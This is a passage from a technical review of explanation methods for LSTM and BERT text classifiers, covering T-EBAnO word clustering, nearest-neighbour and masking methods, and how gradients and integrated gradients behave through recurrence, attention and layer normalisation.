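and reports the cluster with the highest value. The paper's example is "Yesterday I saw a movie that positively surprised me", which a sentiment model labels positive with a probability of about 0.99. With nine words, $K$ can be 2 or 3:

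| $K$ | Words in cluster | nPIR | FIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.990 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.134 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.999 | 0.911 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.000 | 0.267 |

The paper prints 0.228 for the four-word cluster, apparently by mistake. The two-word cluster, presumably "positively surprised", has the best score. Solving the formula for the probabilities shows that deleting this cluster leaves the positive label with a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 1% for the three-word cluster. That difference barely affects the score, so the two-word cluster scores better because it is smaller.

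The weights 0.6 and 0.4 balance a cluster's influence against its size. On 512 news texts, raising the weight on influence from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the average nPIR of the chosen cluster from 0.31 to 0.64, but also increased its share of the text from 11% to 31%. *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features* (Ventura, Greco and colleagues, 2021), the first description of T-EBAnO, divided each cluster's influence by its number of words, which favoured very small clusters more strongly.

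### Which vectors T-EBAnO takes from each model

For BERT, T-EBAnO sums each token's vectors from layers 9 to 12, averages the vectors of the pieces of split words, and applies PCA. Ventura and colleagues chose these layers because they contain the most information about context. But if the classifier uses only the [CLS] vector, the layer-12 word vectors in this sum cannot affect the label.

The LSTM classifier has a 300-entry embedding layer, two bidirectional LSTM layers with 256 units per direction, and a dense layer. T-EBAnO clusters words using only the embedding layer and extracts no hidden states, cell states or gates, so the clusters would be the same if the LSTM layers had random weights. Two uses of "good" in one comment have identical vectors, so they always end up in the same cluster, even if only one of them follows "not". The LSTM layers influence the explanation only when the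 classifier processes the shortened texts.

Recurrent models can also provide word vectors that depend on context. For ULMFiT, a pre-trained language model built from LSTM layers, T-EBAnO uses the LSTM encoder's 400-entry output at each word, so "good" after "not" can end up in a different cluster from "good" elsewhere.

### How often the clusters were influential

Ventura and colleagues tested the BERT classifier on 400 film reviews and the LSTM on 2,250 online comments, which it labels toxic or clean. They also tried deleting all words of one part of speech, deleting one sentence, and deleting two groups of the same kind together. The table gives the share of texts with at least one highly influential group.

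| Group deleted | BERT, no pairs | BERT, with pairs | LSTM, toxic, with pairs | LSTM, clean, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector clusters | 75% | 86% | 98% | 12% |
| Parts of speech | 33% | 70% | 98% | 8% |
| Sentences | 22% | 30% | 76% | 2% |

A simple explanation for the gap between toxic and clean comments, which Ventura and colleagues also suggest, is that a few words can make a comment toxic. Deleting those words makes it clean, but deleting words from a clean comment does not add toxic ones. The LSTM's result is 98% for one class and 12% for the other, a much wider gap than any between the two models.

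These results don't show whether LSTMs or BERT are easier to explain, because the models differed in task, text length and pre-training. The clusters also came from context-dependent vectors in one model and fixed word vectors in the other. For the toxic comments, grouping words by part of speech worked as well as clustering, although it uses nothing from inside the model.

Ventura and colleagues also ran BERT, ULMFiT and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on the same two datasets, one of news topics and one of grammatical acceptability. The best cluster usually scored above 0.5 in all three models, but scores varied more for ULMFiT. The researchers attributed this to its less certain predictions, and the formula supports their explanation. If a deletion lowers the probability to 0.30, the score is 0.71 for a model that started at 0.99 and 0.52 for one that started at 0.70. ULMFiT was also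 less accurate than BERT on the acceptability task, at 71% compared with 81%. A fair comparison of architectures would need models of similar accuracy and confidence.

Individual explanations can still reveal weaknesses in a classifier. BERT wrongly labelled one long, mildly favourable review as negative, and deleting two occurrences of the word "there" changed the label to positive. This is good evidence that the prediction was unstable, but not that "there" expresses a negative opinion.

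T-EBAnO also adds up the scores of the best clusters over many texts to find the words that matter most for each label. Every word in a cluster gets the full cluster score, so a common word can score high because of the other words in its cluster. For positive reviews, "film" scored 0.60 and "great" only 0.20. Subtracting the scores for negative reviews lowered "film" to 0.35 and "great" to 0.17. For the LSTM, one politician's surname ranked second among the words for "toxic", with a score of 0.28, which is a useful warning of bias.

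### Do the clusters beat simpler choices?

To test whether the vectors help, Ventura and colleagues compared the clusters with random groups of words on BERT, using 512 film reviews and 512 news texts. They drew five random groups for every group size from one word to 80% of the text. Among clusters that scored at least 0.9, three quarters contained less than 35% of the words in a film review and less than 50% in a news text. Among random groups that scored as high, three quarters contained less than 55% and 70%, respectively. The random search took about 6 times as long for film reviews and about 4.5 times as long for news.

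The vectors evidently help to find compact groups, but random search is a weak baseline. Clusters of context-free word vectors would have been a more informative baseline, because they could show whether BERT's later layers add anything to ordinary similarity of meaning.

They also compared T-EBAnO with LIME and with SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. After deleting the words that each method selected, they measured how far the label's probability fell in two newly trained BERT models:

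| Dataset | Share deleted | T-EBAnO | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | about 20% | 71% | 48% | 59% |
| News topics | about 30% | 75% | 60% | 61% |

T-EBAnO was also faster, taking 38 seconds per film review on one processor, compared with 304 for LIME and 484 for SHAP. However, the deletion test favours T-EBAnO by design, because T-EBAnO chooses a cluster by deleting its words and measuring the fall in probability, which is also what the test measures. LIME and SHAP score each word separately and do not optimise the deletion of a group. T-EBAnO can also select more words in texts that need it, while LIME and SHAP had to use its average share. The results show that T-EBAnO quickly finds deletions that lower the probability, but they are weaker evidence that its explanations are more faithful. Neither this comparison nor the one with random groups included the LSTM.

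The human survey covered both models, with 12 news texts for BERT and 8 comments for the LSTM. For each text, 108 participants rated the relevance of one highly influential group of words and one neutral group. Their 4,320 ratings largely matched the nPIR scores. This agreement is evidence that the explanations are plausible to people rather than faithful to the models, because Ventura and colleagues used only correctly classified texts and people cannot observe what a model computed.

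Some methods choose word groups by comparing words with [CLS]. In *Explaining Transformers Through Similarity Difference and Uniqueness Masks*, Parola, Jahromi and colleagues rank words by the cosine similarity between their final-layer vectors and the [CLS] vector. One version builds a series of masks, starting with the most similar word and adding the next most similar ones step by step. It weights each mask by the model's predictions on the masked text. A word's score is an average over the selected masks, where each mask counts as its weight if it includes the word and as zero if it doesn't. Because each mask contains all the words of the previous one, a word can never score higher than one that is more similar to [CLS], whatever the model predicts. The ranking therefore depends entirely on final-layer word vectors, which a standard BERT classifier does not use.

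### Other methods and the states they use

Hidden vectors have at least three other uses in explanations. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) and *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (Rajani, Krause and colleagues, 2020) search for training texts with vectors similar to the input's. *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much information about each word a hidden vector retains. DiffMask, introduced in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020), learns which hidden vectors a model does not need.

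| Method | States from a recurrent model | States from BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Final state of each of three bidirectional LSTM layers, plus two dense layers | Not tested |
| Rajani and colleagues | Not tested | Last-layer [CLS] vector |
| Guan and colleagues | LSTM: the vector that feeds the output layer, or all hidden states of one layer | Last-layer [CLS] vector, or all hidden states of one layer |
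| DiffMask | No LSTM tested; no recurrent states masked in its GRU models | Hidden vectors at every layer |

### Nearest training examples

Wallace and colleagues run every training text through the trained model and store the resulting vectors. For a new text, they find the 75 nearest training texts at each layer, which gives 375 neighbours for a model with five layers. Conformity is the share of these neighbours that belong to the predicted class. To score a word, they delete it and measure the fall in conformity instead of the fall in probability.

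Classifying by neighbours barely reduced accuracy. On binary sentiment, the LSTM was 86.7% accurate with its normal output layer and 86.6% accurate with neighbours. In sentences of about 20 words, conformity scores highlighted 3.65 words on average, fewer than probability scores (5.79) or a gradient method (5.32).

Wallace and colleagues ran a test closer to the problem of "not good". They made 66 positive examples with phrases such as "terribly wonderful", where "terribly" only strengthens the praise, and ranked the words from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.1 with gradients, 1.68 with probability and 7.9 with conformity, so the first two methods ranked it as nearly the most negative word.

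Part of this selectivity comes from how coarse conformity is. If all 375 neighbours support the label before and after deleting a word, that word gets a score of exactly zero, even if the probability has changed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a review which praises a film in four ways may get no highlighted words. Conformity also explains the neighbour-based classifier, which replaces the model's usual output layer. The classifier and the output layer may rely on different words even if their accuracy is similar.

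Wallace and colleagues found no neighbours that people could interpret as explanations in their own right ("the model labelled this review negative because it resembles these"), either for sentiment or for SNLI, a dataset where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, they used only the two dense layers after the LSTM.

Rajani and colleagues had more success on SNLI with BERT and RoBERTa, a BERT model with improved pre-training. They rescale every entry of the [CLS] vector by its mean and standard deviation over the training set. If $d_i$ is the squared distance to neighbour $i$, its weight is

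$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-d_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j/T)},$$

where a smaller $T$ concentrates the weight on the closest neighbours. The weights of all neighbours with a given label add up to that label's probability. The last-layer [CLS] vector worked better than pooled word vectors or other layers, as one might expect, since the classifier uses this vector.

To test whether neighbours matter, the researchers removed the 10% of training examples that the search retrieved most often and trained BERT again. Accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing random examples. The figures are averages over three runs on only 1,666 training examples. They show that frequently retrieved examples are important for training as a group, but not that the nearest neighbours of one text caused its prediction. Testing that would require removing those neighbours and checking the prediction for that text.

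The neighbours helped find faults in the data. BERT wrongly predicted a contradiction for a sentence pair about a man in a white and orange shirt, and the nearest examples were contradictions that mentioned colours. LIME confirmed that the model relied on the colour words. Adding edited examples to the training data fixed this error but taught the model to associate "not" with contradiction, and its accuracy on entailment examples with a negation fell by 10%. In another test, Rajani and colleagues gave 10% of the training examples wrong labels. Their search found 73% of these, and 84% of the examples it flagged were mislabelled.

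Attention and recurrence may not be the reason BERT's neighbours seem easier to interpret than an LSTM's, since Rajani and colleagues used a pre-trained model and looked for patterns in its errors.

### How much a state retains about each word

Guan and colleagues apply one definition to every architecture. They add random noise to each word's input vector and learn how much noise each word tolerates before a chosen state changes. If a state hardly changes when the vector for "the" becomes very noisy, it has discarded most of the information about "the". For a state $s = \Phi(x)$, they minimise

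$$L(\sigma) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma_i \;+\; \frac{1}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\lVert\Phi(x+\varepsilon)-s\rVert^2}{\sigma_S^2}\right],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the noise on word $i$, $d$ is the length of a word vector, $\sigma_S^2$ is the state's variance, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The first term rewards more noise and the second penalises changes to the state. A large $\sigma_i$ therefore means that little information about the word remains.

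Guan and colleagues applied this to BERT, a Transformer without pre-training, an LSTM and a convolutional network, trained on the same three datasets. On SST-2, the state that feeds BERT's output layer retained mostly meaningful words such as "film" and "comedy", while the other three models often retained words like "and" and "the". The LSTM and the convolutional network tended to use runs of neighbouring words, while BERT and the other Transformer used separate segments. In one review, the LSTM kept "rare bird has more than enough charm" and lost "memorable" later in the sentence. Guan and colleagues attribute this to recurrence, which they think makes it hard to filter out single words.

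The Transformer that was not pre-trained on text is a valuable control. It shares BERT's architecture but also failed to separate meaningful words from the rest, which suggests that BERT's advantage here comes largely from pre-training. The preference for runs of words looks more like an effect of architecture, although much of the evidence comes from a few example sentences.

Comparing the size of $\sigma_i$ between models is risky. If one model's word vectors are twice as long as another's and its first-layer weights are half as large, the two can compute the same function, but the first tolerates twice the noise. Comparing words within one model avoids this problem. Like a probe, the measure may reflect information that a state retains but that doesn't affect the label. When Guan and colleagues analyse BERT's last layer as a whole, they include the word vectors that a [CLS] classifier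 never uses.

### Learning which states the model can do without

DiffMask tests use more directly. At each layer, a small network looks at every hidden vector $h_i$ and outputs a mask value $z_i$. The method then replaces the vector by

$$\hat h_i = z_i h_i + (1-z_i)\,b,$$

where $b$ is a baseline vector learned for that layer, and runs the remaining layers. Training minimises the number of non-zero mask values while keeping the new output close to the original one. A value of zero means that the model can reach about the same prediction without that vector.

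De Cao and colleagues train the small network on a whole dataset because searching one text at a time can give misleading explanations, an error they call hindsight bias. Suppose a model decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest sufficient input keeps a single 8, since "8" alone gets the same answer, but the model had to take account of all the 8s and 1s to answer correctly.

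This task used a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM but without a separate cell state. A feed-forward layer before the GRU picked out the relevant digits, so the researchers knew which of that layer's outputs should count. DiffMask's scores diverged from the correct ones by 0.00, compared with 0.24 for the method of Guan and colleagues and 0.27 for integrated gradients. The masks covered the feed-forward outputs, not the GRU's own states. In a second GRU experiment, on sentiment, the researchers masked only input words.

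On a BERT-base sentiment classifier, DiffMask replaced 67.6% of the hidden vectors, and the F1 score rose from 37.9% to 38.9%. Individual predictions may still have changed, but the training objective limits how far they can move. The hidden vectors at [CLS] and the separator were the most important, even though the model could do without both tokens in its input. In layer 12, the final layer, only the [CLS] vector can affect the label of a [CLS] classifier, so it should get the highest score. It did in 99% of cases with DiffMask and in 71% with a competing method based on added noise.

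DiffMask's learned baseline is a possible weakness. When De Cao and colleagues fitted the masks and baseline to a single text, DiffMask replaced every hidden vector at every layer and still kept the prediction, evidently because the baseline had come to encode it. Sharing one baseline across a dataset makes this much harder.

In a one-directional, single-layer LSTM, DiffMask would have to mask the cell state along with the hidden state. A low score at "was" would then mean that the LSTM can make its prediction without the text up to and including that word, whereas in BERT it means only that the model can make its prediction without that one vector.

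## Gradients through time steps and through layers

Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, while masking and deletion require many runs of the classifier. The gradient gives the rate at which the label's score would change if any one entry of a word's vector changed slightly, for every entry of every word's vector. The backward pass goes back through the time steps in an LSTM and down through the layers in BERT, so a word's gradient can fade or cancel for different reasons in the two models.

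### Three ways to score a word

Let $F$ be the label's score before softmax, $x_j$ the vector of word $j$, and $b_j$ a baseline vector that stands for the word's absence. The usual scores are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient norm:}\quad & \left\lVert \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\right\rVert_2\\
\text{gradient times input:}\quad & x_j^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\\
\text{integrated gradients:}\quad & (x_j-b_j)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\Big(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\Big)
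\end{aligned}
$$

The norm measures sensitivity and has no sign. Gradient times input estimates how much the score would fall if the word's vector shrank to zero, assuming that $F$ changes linearly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, where $m$ is the number of steps. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) points out that integrated gradients with one step and a zero baseline is the same as gradient times input.

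In an invented classifier, each word's vector has a single entry and the score for "positive" is $F = x_1x_2$. With $x_1=-1$ for "not" and $x_2=2$ for "good", the score is −2. The gradient is 2 for "not" and −1 for "good".

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline, 10 steps | −1.1 | −1.1 | −2.2 |
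| Integrated gradients, zero baseline, exact | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If a score is the product of two words' values, gradient times input assigns the full product to each word, so the attributions sum to twice the score. Both models contain many such products, since an LSTM multiplies gates by signals and BERT multiplies attention weights by vectors.

Integrated gradients also helps with saturation, where a function has levelled off and its gradient is close to zero. With two labels, the slope of the probability is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.0099 at $p=0.99$. For the other two methods, starting from the probability instead of the score before softmax multiplies every word's result by this factor, which leaves the ranking of words unchanged. In integrated gradients the factor varies along the path, so the ranking can change. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) therefore treats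 the two starting points as separate configurations. With two baselines and two step counts (100 and 1,000), this gives eight versions of integrated gradients.

### Back through the LSTM's cell state

If the gates and the cell input stay fixed, each step multiplies the gradient through the cell state by the forget gate. From step $t$ to the last step $T$, the direct path is therefore

$$\left.\frac{\partial c_T}{\partial c_t}\right|_{\text{direct}} = \operatorname{diag}\big(f_{t+1}\odot f_{t+2}\odot\cdots\odot f_T\big).$$

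A forget gate of 0.9 leaves 0.12 of the gradient after 20 steps and 0.005 after 50.

*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) gives an approximation with faster decay, in which the gradient is multiplied by $o_t\odot(1-\tanh^2(c_t))\odot f_t$ at every step. This seems to overstate the decay along the direct path, which passes through the output gate and the $\tanh$ only once, at the end. If the three factors are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the approximation leaves about $10^{-9}$ of the gradient after 20 steps, while the direct path leaves $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9^{20}$, or about 0.05.

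The rest of the gradient goes through the hidden state, which enters the gates and the cell input at the next step:

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = \operatorname{diag}\big(f_t(1-f_t)c_{t-1}\big)U_f + \operatorname{diag}\big(i_t(1-i_t)z_t\big)U_i + \operatorname{diag}\big(i_t(1-z_t^2)\big)U_z,$$

with all products inside the brackets taken entry by entry. Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *h-detach*, write each step of the gradient as the sum of a cell-state part and a hidden-state part. Multiplying out $n$ steps gives $2^n$ products, and only one of them stays in the cell state throughout. Between "The" and "good" there are 16.

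For the example sentence, the hidden-state paths are the interesting ones because the terms with $U_f$, $U_i$, $U_z$ and the corresponding term for the output gate contain the entire effect of "not" on the gates at "good". The product of forget gates measures only how much of what the LSTM stored at "not" remains at the end.

The weights determine which paths dominate. Kanuparthi and colleagues show that large $U$ matrices make the hidden-state terms grow until they outweigh the cell-state path. They tested each path by blocking its gradients at random during training. In a task that required remembering ten symbols over a delay of 300 steps, ordinary training reached about 82% accuracy at best, and blocking some of the hidden-state gradients raised this to 100%. When they blocked cell-state gradients on images of digits read one pixel at a time (784 steps), no run got above 60%, compared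 with 98.5% for ordinary training. The cell state evidently carries the gradient from distant inputs in these tasks. However, blocking hidden-state gradients brought no benefit in language modelling, so the balance may be different for text.

### Do LSTM gradients miss early words?

Ismail and colleagues tested this on synthetic sequences of 100 steps. Each step had 100 features of random noise, and the label depended on a block of ones that they added or subtracted in one part of the sequence. They compared the gradients with the known location of the block, using an overlap score between 0 and 1.

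| Model | Early block: accuracy / overlap | Middle block: accuracy / overlap | Late block: accuracy / overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4% / 0.000 | 98.6% / 0.000 | 100% / 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7% / 0.000 | 53.2% / 0.000 | 100% / 0.013 |
| LSTM with mean pooling | 99.9% / 0.007 | 100% / 0.038 | 99.9% / 0.033 |

The early block can't be used to evaluate explanations, because the plain LSTM had not learned the task. On the middle block, the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time, so it must have used the middle steps, but its gradients showed importance only in the last few steps. The overlap score also depends on how large the gradients are, and even the best model in the study reached only 0.124, so the values are useful mainly for comparing models.

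Brain scans gave stronger evidence. In each series, a person performed a task and then rested, and a classifier given only the rest period could do no better than random guessing. Yet more than 70% of the features that ranked in the top 10% by the LSTM's gradients came from the rest period. Removing the top features lowered accuracy by 2%. Ismail and colleagues also built a modified LSTM in which every step can attend to earlier inputs. Removing the features selected with this model lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the ordinary LSTM had relied more on those features than on the ones selected with its own gradients.

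Saturation plausibly explains how an LSTM can use an input that has almost no gradient. If the cell input is tanh(3), the LSTM stores 0.995, nearly the maximum, but the slope is only 0.01. Integrated gradients should recover some of this contribution, because its path passes through smaller inputs where the slope is larger. These experiments used only plain gradients and no text.

### Bidirectional reading

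A bidirectional LSTM that classifies from both end states puts the first and last words next to the output and leaves the middle words furthest away. In a text of 101 words with forget gates of 0.9, the direct-path factors are:

| Word | Forward direction | Backward direction |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00003 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Last | 1 | 0.00003 |

This pattern fits the tiny gradients that Maini and colleagues measured at the middle words early in training. It doesn't fit the results of Ismail and colleagues, whose bidirectional LSTM failed on the early block and succeeded on the late one, although a bidirectional design is symmetrical. A likely reason is that their classifier used the last row of the LSTM's output, where the backward direction has processed only the final step.

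Mean pooling changes the distances again. In a one-directional LSTM, an early word reaches the classifier through its own hidden state and all the later ones, while the last word reaches it only through its own. With forget gates of 0.9, the direct-path factor of an early word is about ten times that of the last word. A heat map that fades towards one end of a text may therefore reflect how the classifier is attached. Placing the same words elsewhere in the text and seeing whether the fading moves can help check this.

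### Down through BERT's layers

Each of BERT's 24 blocks adds its output to its input and normalises the sum. If $J_{\text{block}}$ and $J_{\text{LN}}$ are the matrices of derivatives of the block and the normalisation, the gradient passes through

$$J_{\text{LN}}\,(I + J_{\text{block}}),$$

where the identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual connection. Multiplying out all 24 gives about 16.8 million products. The one that skips every block never leaves its position, so in a [CLS] classifier it connects only [CLS] to the label. The gradient of any other word has to pass through attention at least once.

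An attention head's output at position $i$ is $y_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. Changing token $j$ affects this sum in two ways. It changes $v_j$, which counts in proportion to the weight $A_{ij}$, and it changes the raw score $s_{ij}$ and therefore the weights themselves:

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,(v_j-y_i).$$

If a head gives "not" a weight of 0.98, then $y_i$ nearly equals $v_j$ and this second term almost vanishes. The gradient then reflects what the head copied from "not" but barely reflects the head's selection of "not". A saturated gate in an LSTM has the same effect.

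BERT has no equivalent of a product of forget gates that shrinks with the distance between words. In *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, gradients in encoders of BERT's type do not vanish as they pass down through the layers at the start of training. They confirmed this in an 18-layer translation model. They also point out that later blocks have more weight in the output because fewer normalisations follow them.

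BERT learns a preference for nearby words. Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly each hidden vector responds to the input tokens. The nearest neighbours contributed most at every depth, though tokens more than ten positions away gained influence in the deeper layers. The [CLS] token did not follow this local pattern.

### What layer normalisation does to gradient times input

Multiplying a vector by 2 doubles its mean and its standard deviation, so layer normalisation returns the same result. Gradient times input, summed over a vector's entries, measures how the model's output changes as the vector is rescaled. At the input of a layer normalisation, this sum is therefore almost zero, whatever the model predicts.

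Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, give the exact factor. Software adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If $R$ is the gradient-times-input score of an entry, and $x$ and $y$ are the vectors before and after normalisation (without the learned scale and shift), then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\operatorname{Var}[x]}\,\sum_i R(y_i).$$

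In Hugging Face's BERT, $\epsilon$ is $10^{-12}$. With a variance of 1, one part in a trillion of the total is left.

For example, the vector $x=(1,2,6)$ has mean 3 and standard deviation 2.16, so the normalised vector is $(-0.93,-0.46,1.39)$. If $F$ is the last entry, 1.39, its gradient with respect to $x$ is $(0.044,-0.055,0.011)$. Gradient times input then gives scores of 0.044, −0.110 and 0.066, which are individually nonzero but add up to zero.

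The loss at each normalisation does not compound to $(10^{-12})^{24}$ over the whole network. Below each normalisation is a sum of a block's input and output, and the output does not grow in proportion to the input, so the total can become large again one block further down. But the total no longer has a fixed relation to the prediction. Ali and colleagues compared the summed scores with the output of a Transformer trained on SST-2 and found poor agreement. In a Transformer for images of digits, the two were almost anticorrelated.

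Because BERT normalises the sum of a token's word-piece, position and segment vectors, the formula also implies that their three gradient-times-input scores must sum to zero, although Ali and colleagues do not discuss this. If the word piece "good" scores 0.3, its position and segment vectors together score −0.3. The word-piece score alone can still be informative, but it is not a share of the prediction.

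The cancellation damages the total of the scores more than their ranking. In one test, Ali and colleagues hid all the words of a text and restored them in order of their scores, measuring the probability of the correct label as they did so. On SST-2, this probability averaged 0.847 when the words were ordered by gradient times input, compared with 0.664 for a random order. Treating the divisor in the normalisation as a constant raised the gradient times input average to 0.907, which suggests that the cancellation also harms the ranking somewhat.

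Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, avoid the cancellation by multiplying gradient and input entry by entry and taking the length of the resulting vector. For the three entries above, this gives 0.14 instead of 0. The score has no sign, so it cannot show whether "good" counts for or against "negative". In their deletion tests on four sentiment datasets, it behaved much like the plain gradient norm. Both were fairly stable when Wu and Ong fine-tuned BERT again from a different random start, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.91.

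### Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients explains the difference between the predictions for an input and a baseline, so the attributions depend on the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with a score near zero, and for text an all-zero vector, on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. But two baselines with a score of zero can give different attributions. In the $x_1x_2$ example, (0, 0) and (1, 0) both have a score of zero, but the first gives "not" and "good" −1 each, while the second gives "not" −2 and "good" 0. If 1 is the value for a neutral word such as "very", the second baseline is as reasonable as the first.

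With a zero baseline, inputs close to zero also get almost no score, because integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes this weakness for images, where black objects can disappear from the explanation. A word with a short vector has the same disadvantage.

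Layer normalisation makes the problem worse. *LibraGrad* (2024) proves that integrated gradients through it tends to zero as $\epsilon$ does, given a zero baseline and a fixed number of steps. Scaling a vector down to a fiftieth of its full size leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged, so the gradients at the usual 50 points add up to almost nothing. With a variance of 1 and BERT's $\epsilon$, half of the change in the normalised vector happens below 0.0000006 of full size, so capturing it would take millions of evenly spaced steps.

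How far this affects BERT depends on where the scaling starts. The following are inferences from the equations:

- If every token's summed embedding shrinks to zero before the first normalisation, BERT processes the full sentence at every step, and each token's total comes out near zero. Captum's convergence delta would reveal the error.
- If only the word-piece vectors shrink, the position and segment vectors remain. The path is much smoother, but normalisation stretches what is left to full size, so the baseline is a token that consists of position and segment.
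- If the scaling starts after the first normalisation, the next block adds learned constants that do not shrink. These prevent a complete collapse, although much of the change may still happen close to zero.

A zero baseline is risky for BERT, and using the vector of the padding or mask token instead avoids the zero point. For an LSTM without normalisation, zero is a reasonable default because the gates then depend only on the previous hidden state and the learned constants, and the score can change gradually along the path.

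### Gradients at an intermediate time step or layer

An explanation can also use the gradient with respect to a hidden vector inside the model. In an LSTM, the hidden state at "was" may contain information from "The film was", and the state at "not" may contain it again, so adding scores over time steps can count the same information repeatedly. The gradient at $h_3$ also misses the content that the cell state $c_3$ carries forward. In a single-layer LSTM that classifies from its final state, $h_3$ acts only through the gates and the cell input of the next step. Adding the scores for $h_3$ and $c_3$ would count the effect through $h_3$ twice, because the gradient that PyTorch computes for $c_3$ already includes it.

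In BERT, the vectors at all positions of one layer together determine the prediction, so their scores can be compared and added. But the vector at "good" may contain information from "not", so Pascual and colleagues also traced gradients back to the input tokens.

Integrated gradients at a hidden layer needs a path for the hidden vectors. One option is to scale the hidden vectors themselves, but this can produce states the model never computes. *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs* (2022) instead changes the input of an image network step by step and integrates the gradients at the hidden layer. Every hidden state on this path results from some input, even if that input is unusual.

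*LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients within single Transformer layers to split each output vector into contributions from the layer's input vectors. As an alternative to zero, it uses the vector of the token under study as the baseline. The token's own contribution is then zero, because its vector equals the baseline. *LIG* therefore takes the token's own contribution from the zero baseline and rescales it. Suppose the zero baseline gives 0.6 for the token itself and 0.3 for the others, and the new baseline gives 0.15 for the others. The token's own contribution becomes 0.6 × 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.3. Its share is two thirds in both cases, so the zero baseline still determines how much of a vector is attributed to its own token.

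### Does a middle layer give better explanations?

Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, argue that gradients should stop at a later layer, because the early layers add information about language that has little to do with the task. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute gradient times hidden state for every entry of every vector at layer $l$.
2. Feed the layer's hidden vectors into the model's pre-training output layer, as Kao and colleagues did with BERT, to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position.
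3. Keep the probabilities of the tokens that occur in the text, and use them to distribute each position's scores among those tokens.
4. Add up each token's scores and set negative totals to zero.

They tested this on RoBERTa-base by revealing the highest-scoring tokens first and, separately, by hiding the lowest-scoring tokens first. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve. Higher values are better for revealing, and Hou and Castanon treat lower values as better for hiding.

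| Scores from | SST-2, revealing | SST-2, hiding | AG News, revealing | AG News, hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, without steps 2 and 3 | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Layer 6 | 0.854 | 0.617 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Layer 7 | 0.867 | 0.609 | not among the best | not among the best |
| Layer 8 | 0.836 | 0.660 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |

The hiding result is hard to interpret because Hou and Castanon describe the hiding game in two conflicting ways. In their main text, the least important tokens are hidden first, so accuracy should stay high for as long as possible and a low area would normally be a bad sign. Their appendix describes hiding the most important tokens first, and only that order makes a low area good. The revealing results don't have this problem.

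Hou and Castanon chose the best layers using the same texts on which they report results, so the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new data. The best layer also differed between datasets. On AG News, layer 6 had about the same revealing score as integrated gradients (0.897) and occlusion (0.894), but integrated gradients had a much better hiding score (0.661). On SST-2, the competing methods ran on the larger RoBERTa model, so only the comparison with layer 0 is fair.

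Replacing gradient times hidden state with a plain gradient method nearly eliminated the advantage on AG News. Revealing scores were 0.883 for the original method, 0.891 at layer 6 and 0.847 at layer 7. A middle layer can therefore help or hurt, and there is no rule for choosing one without testing.

Hou and Castanon also listed the 50 most important tokens for each label. On SST-2, the positive and negative lists from their layer-7 scores shared no tokens, while those from integrated gradients shared five, including "stupid" and "tedious". The lack of overlap makes the layer-7 lists more plausible, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a classifier may well use the same word for both labels. For example, "good" can support the positive label on its own and the negative label in "not good".

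The method can also miss the role of "not" in the example sentence. If BERT has already moved the negation into the vector at "good" by layer 7, the pre-training output layer will probably still decode that vector mainly as "good", so "good" gets the score. The explanation for "negative" then highlights a positive word, while "not", which changed that word's meaning in an earlier layer, may get almost nothing.

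## Passing relevance back through gates, attention and normalisation

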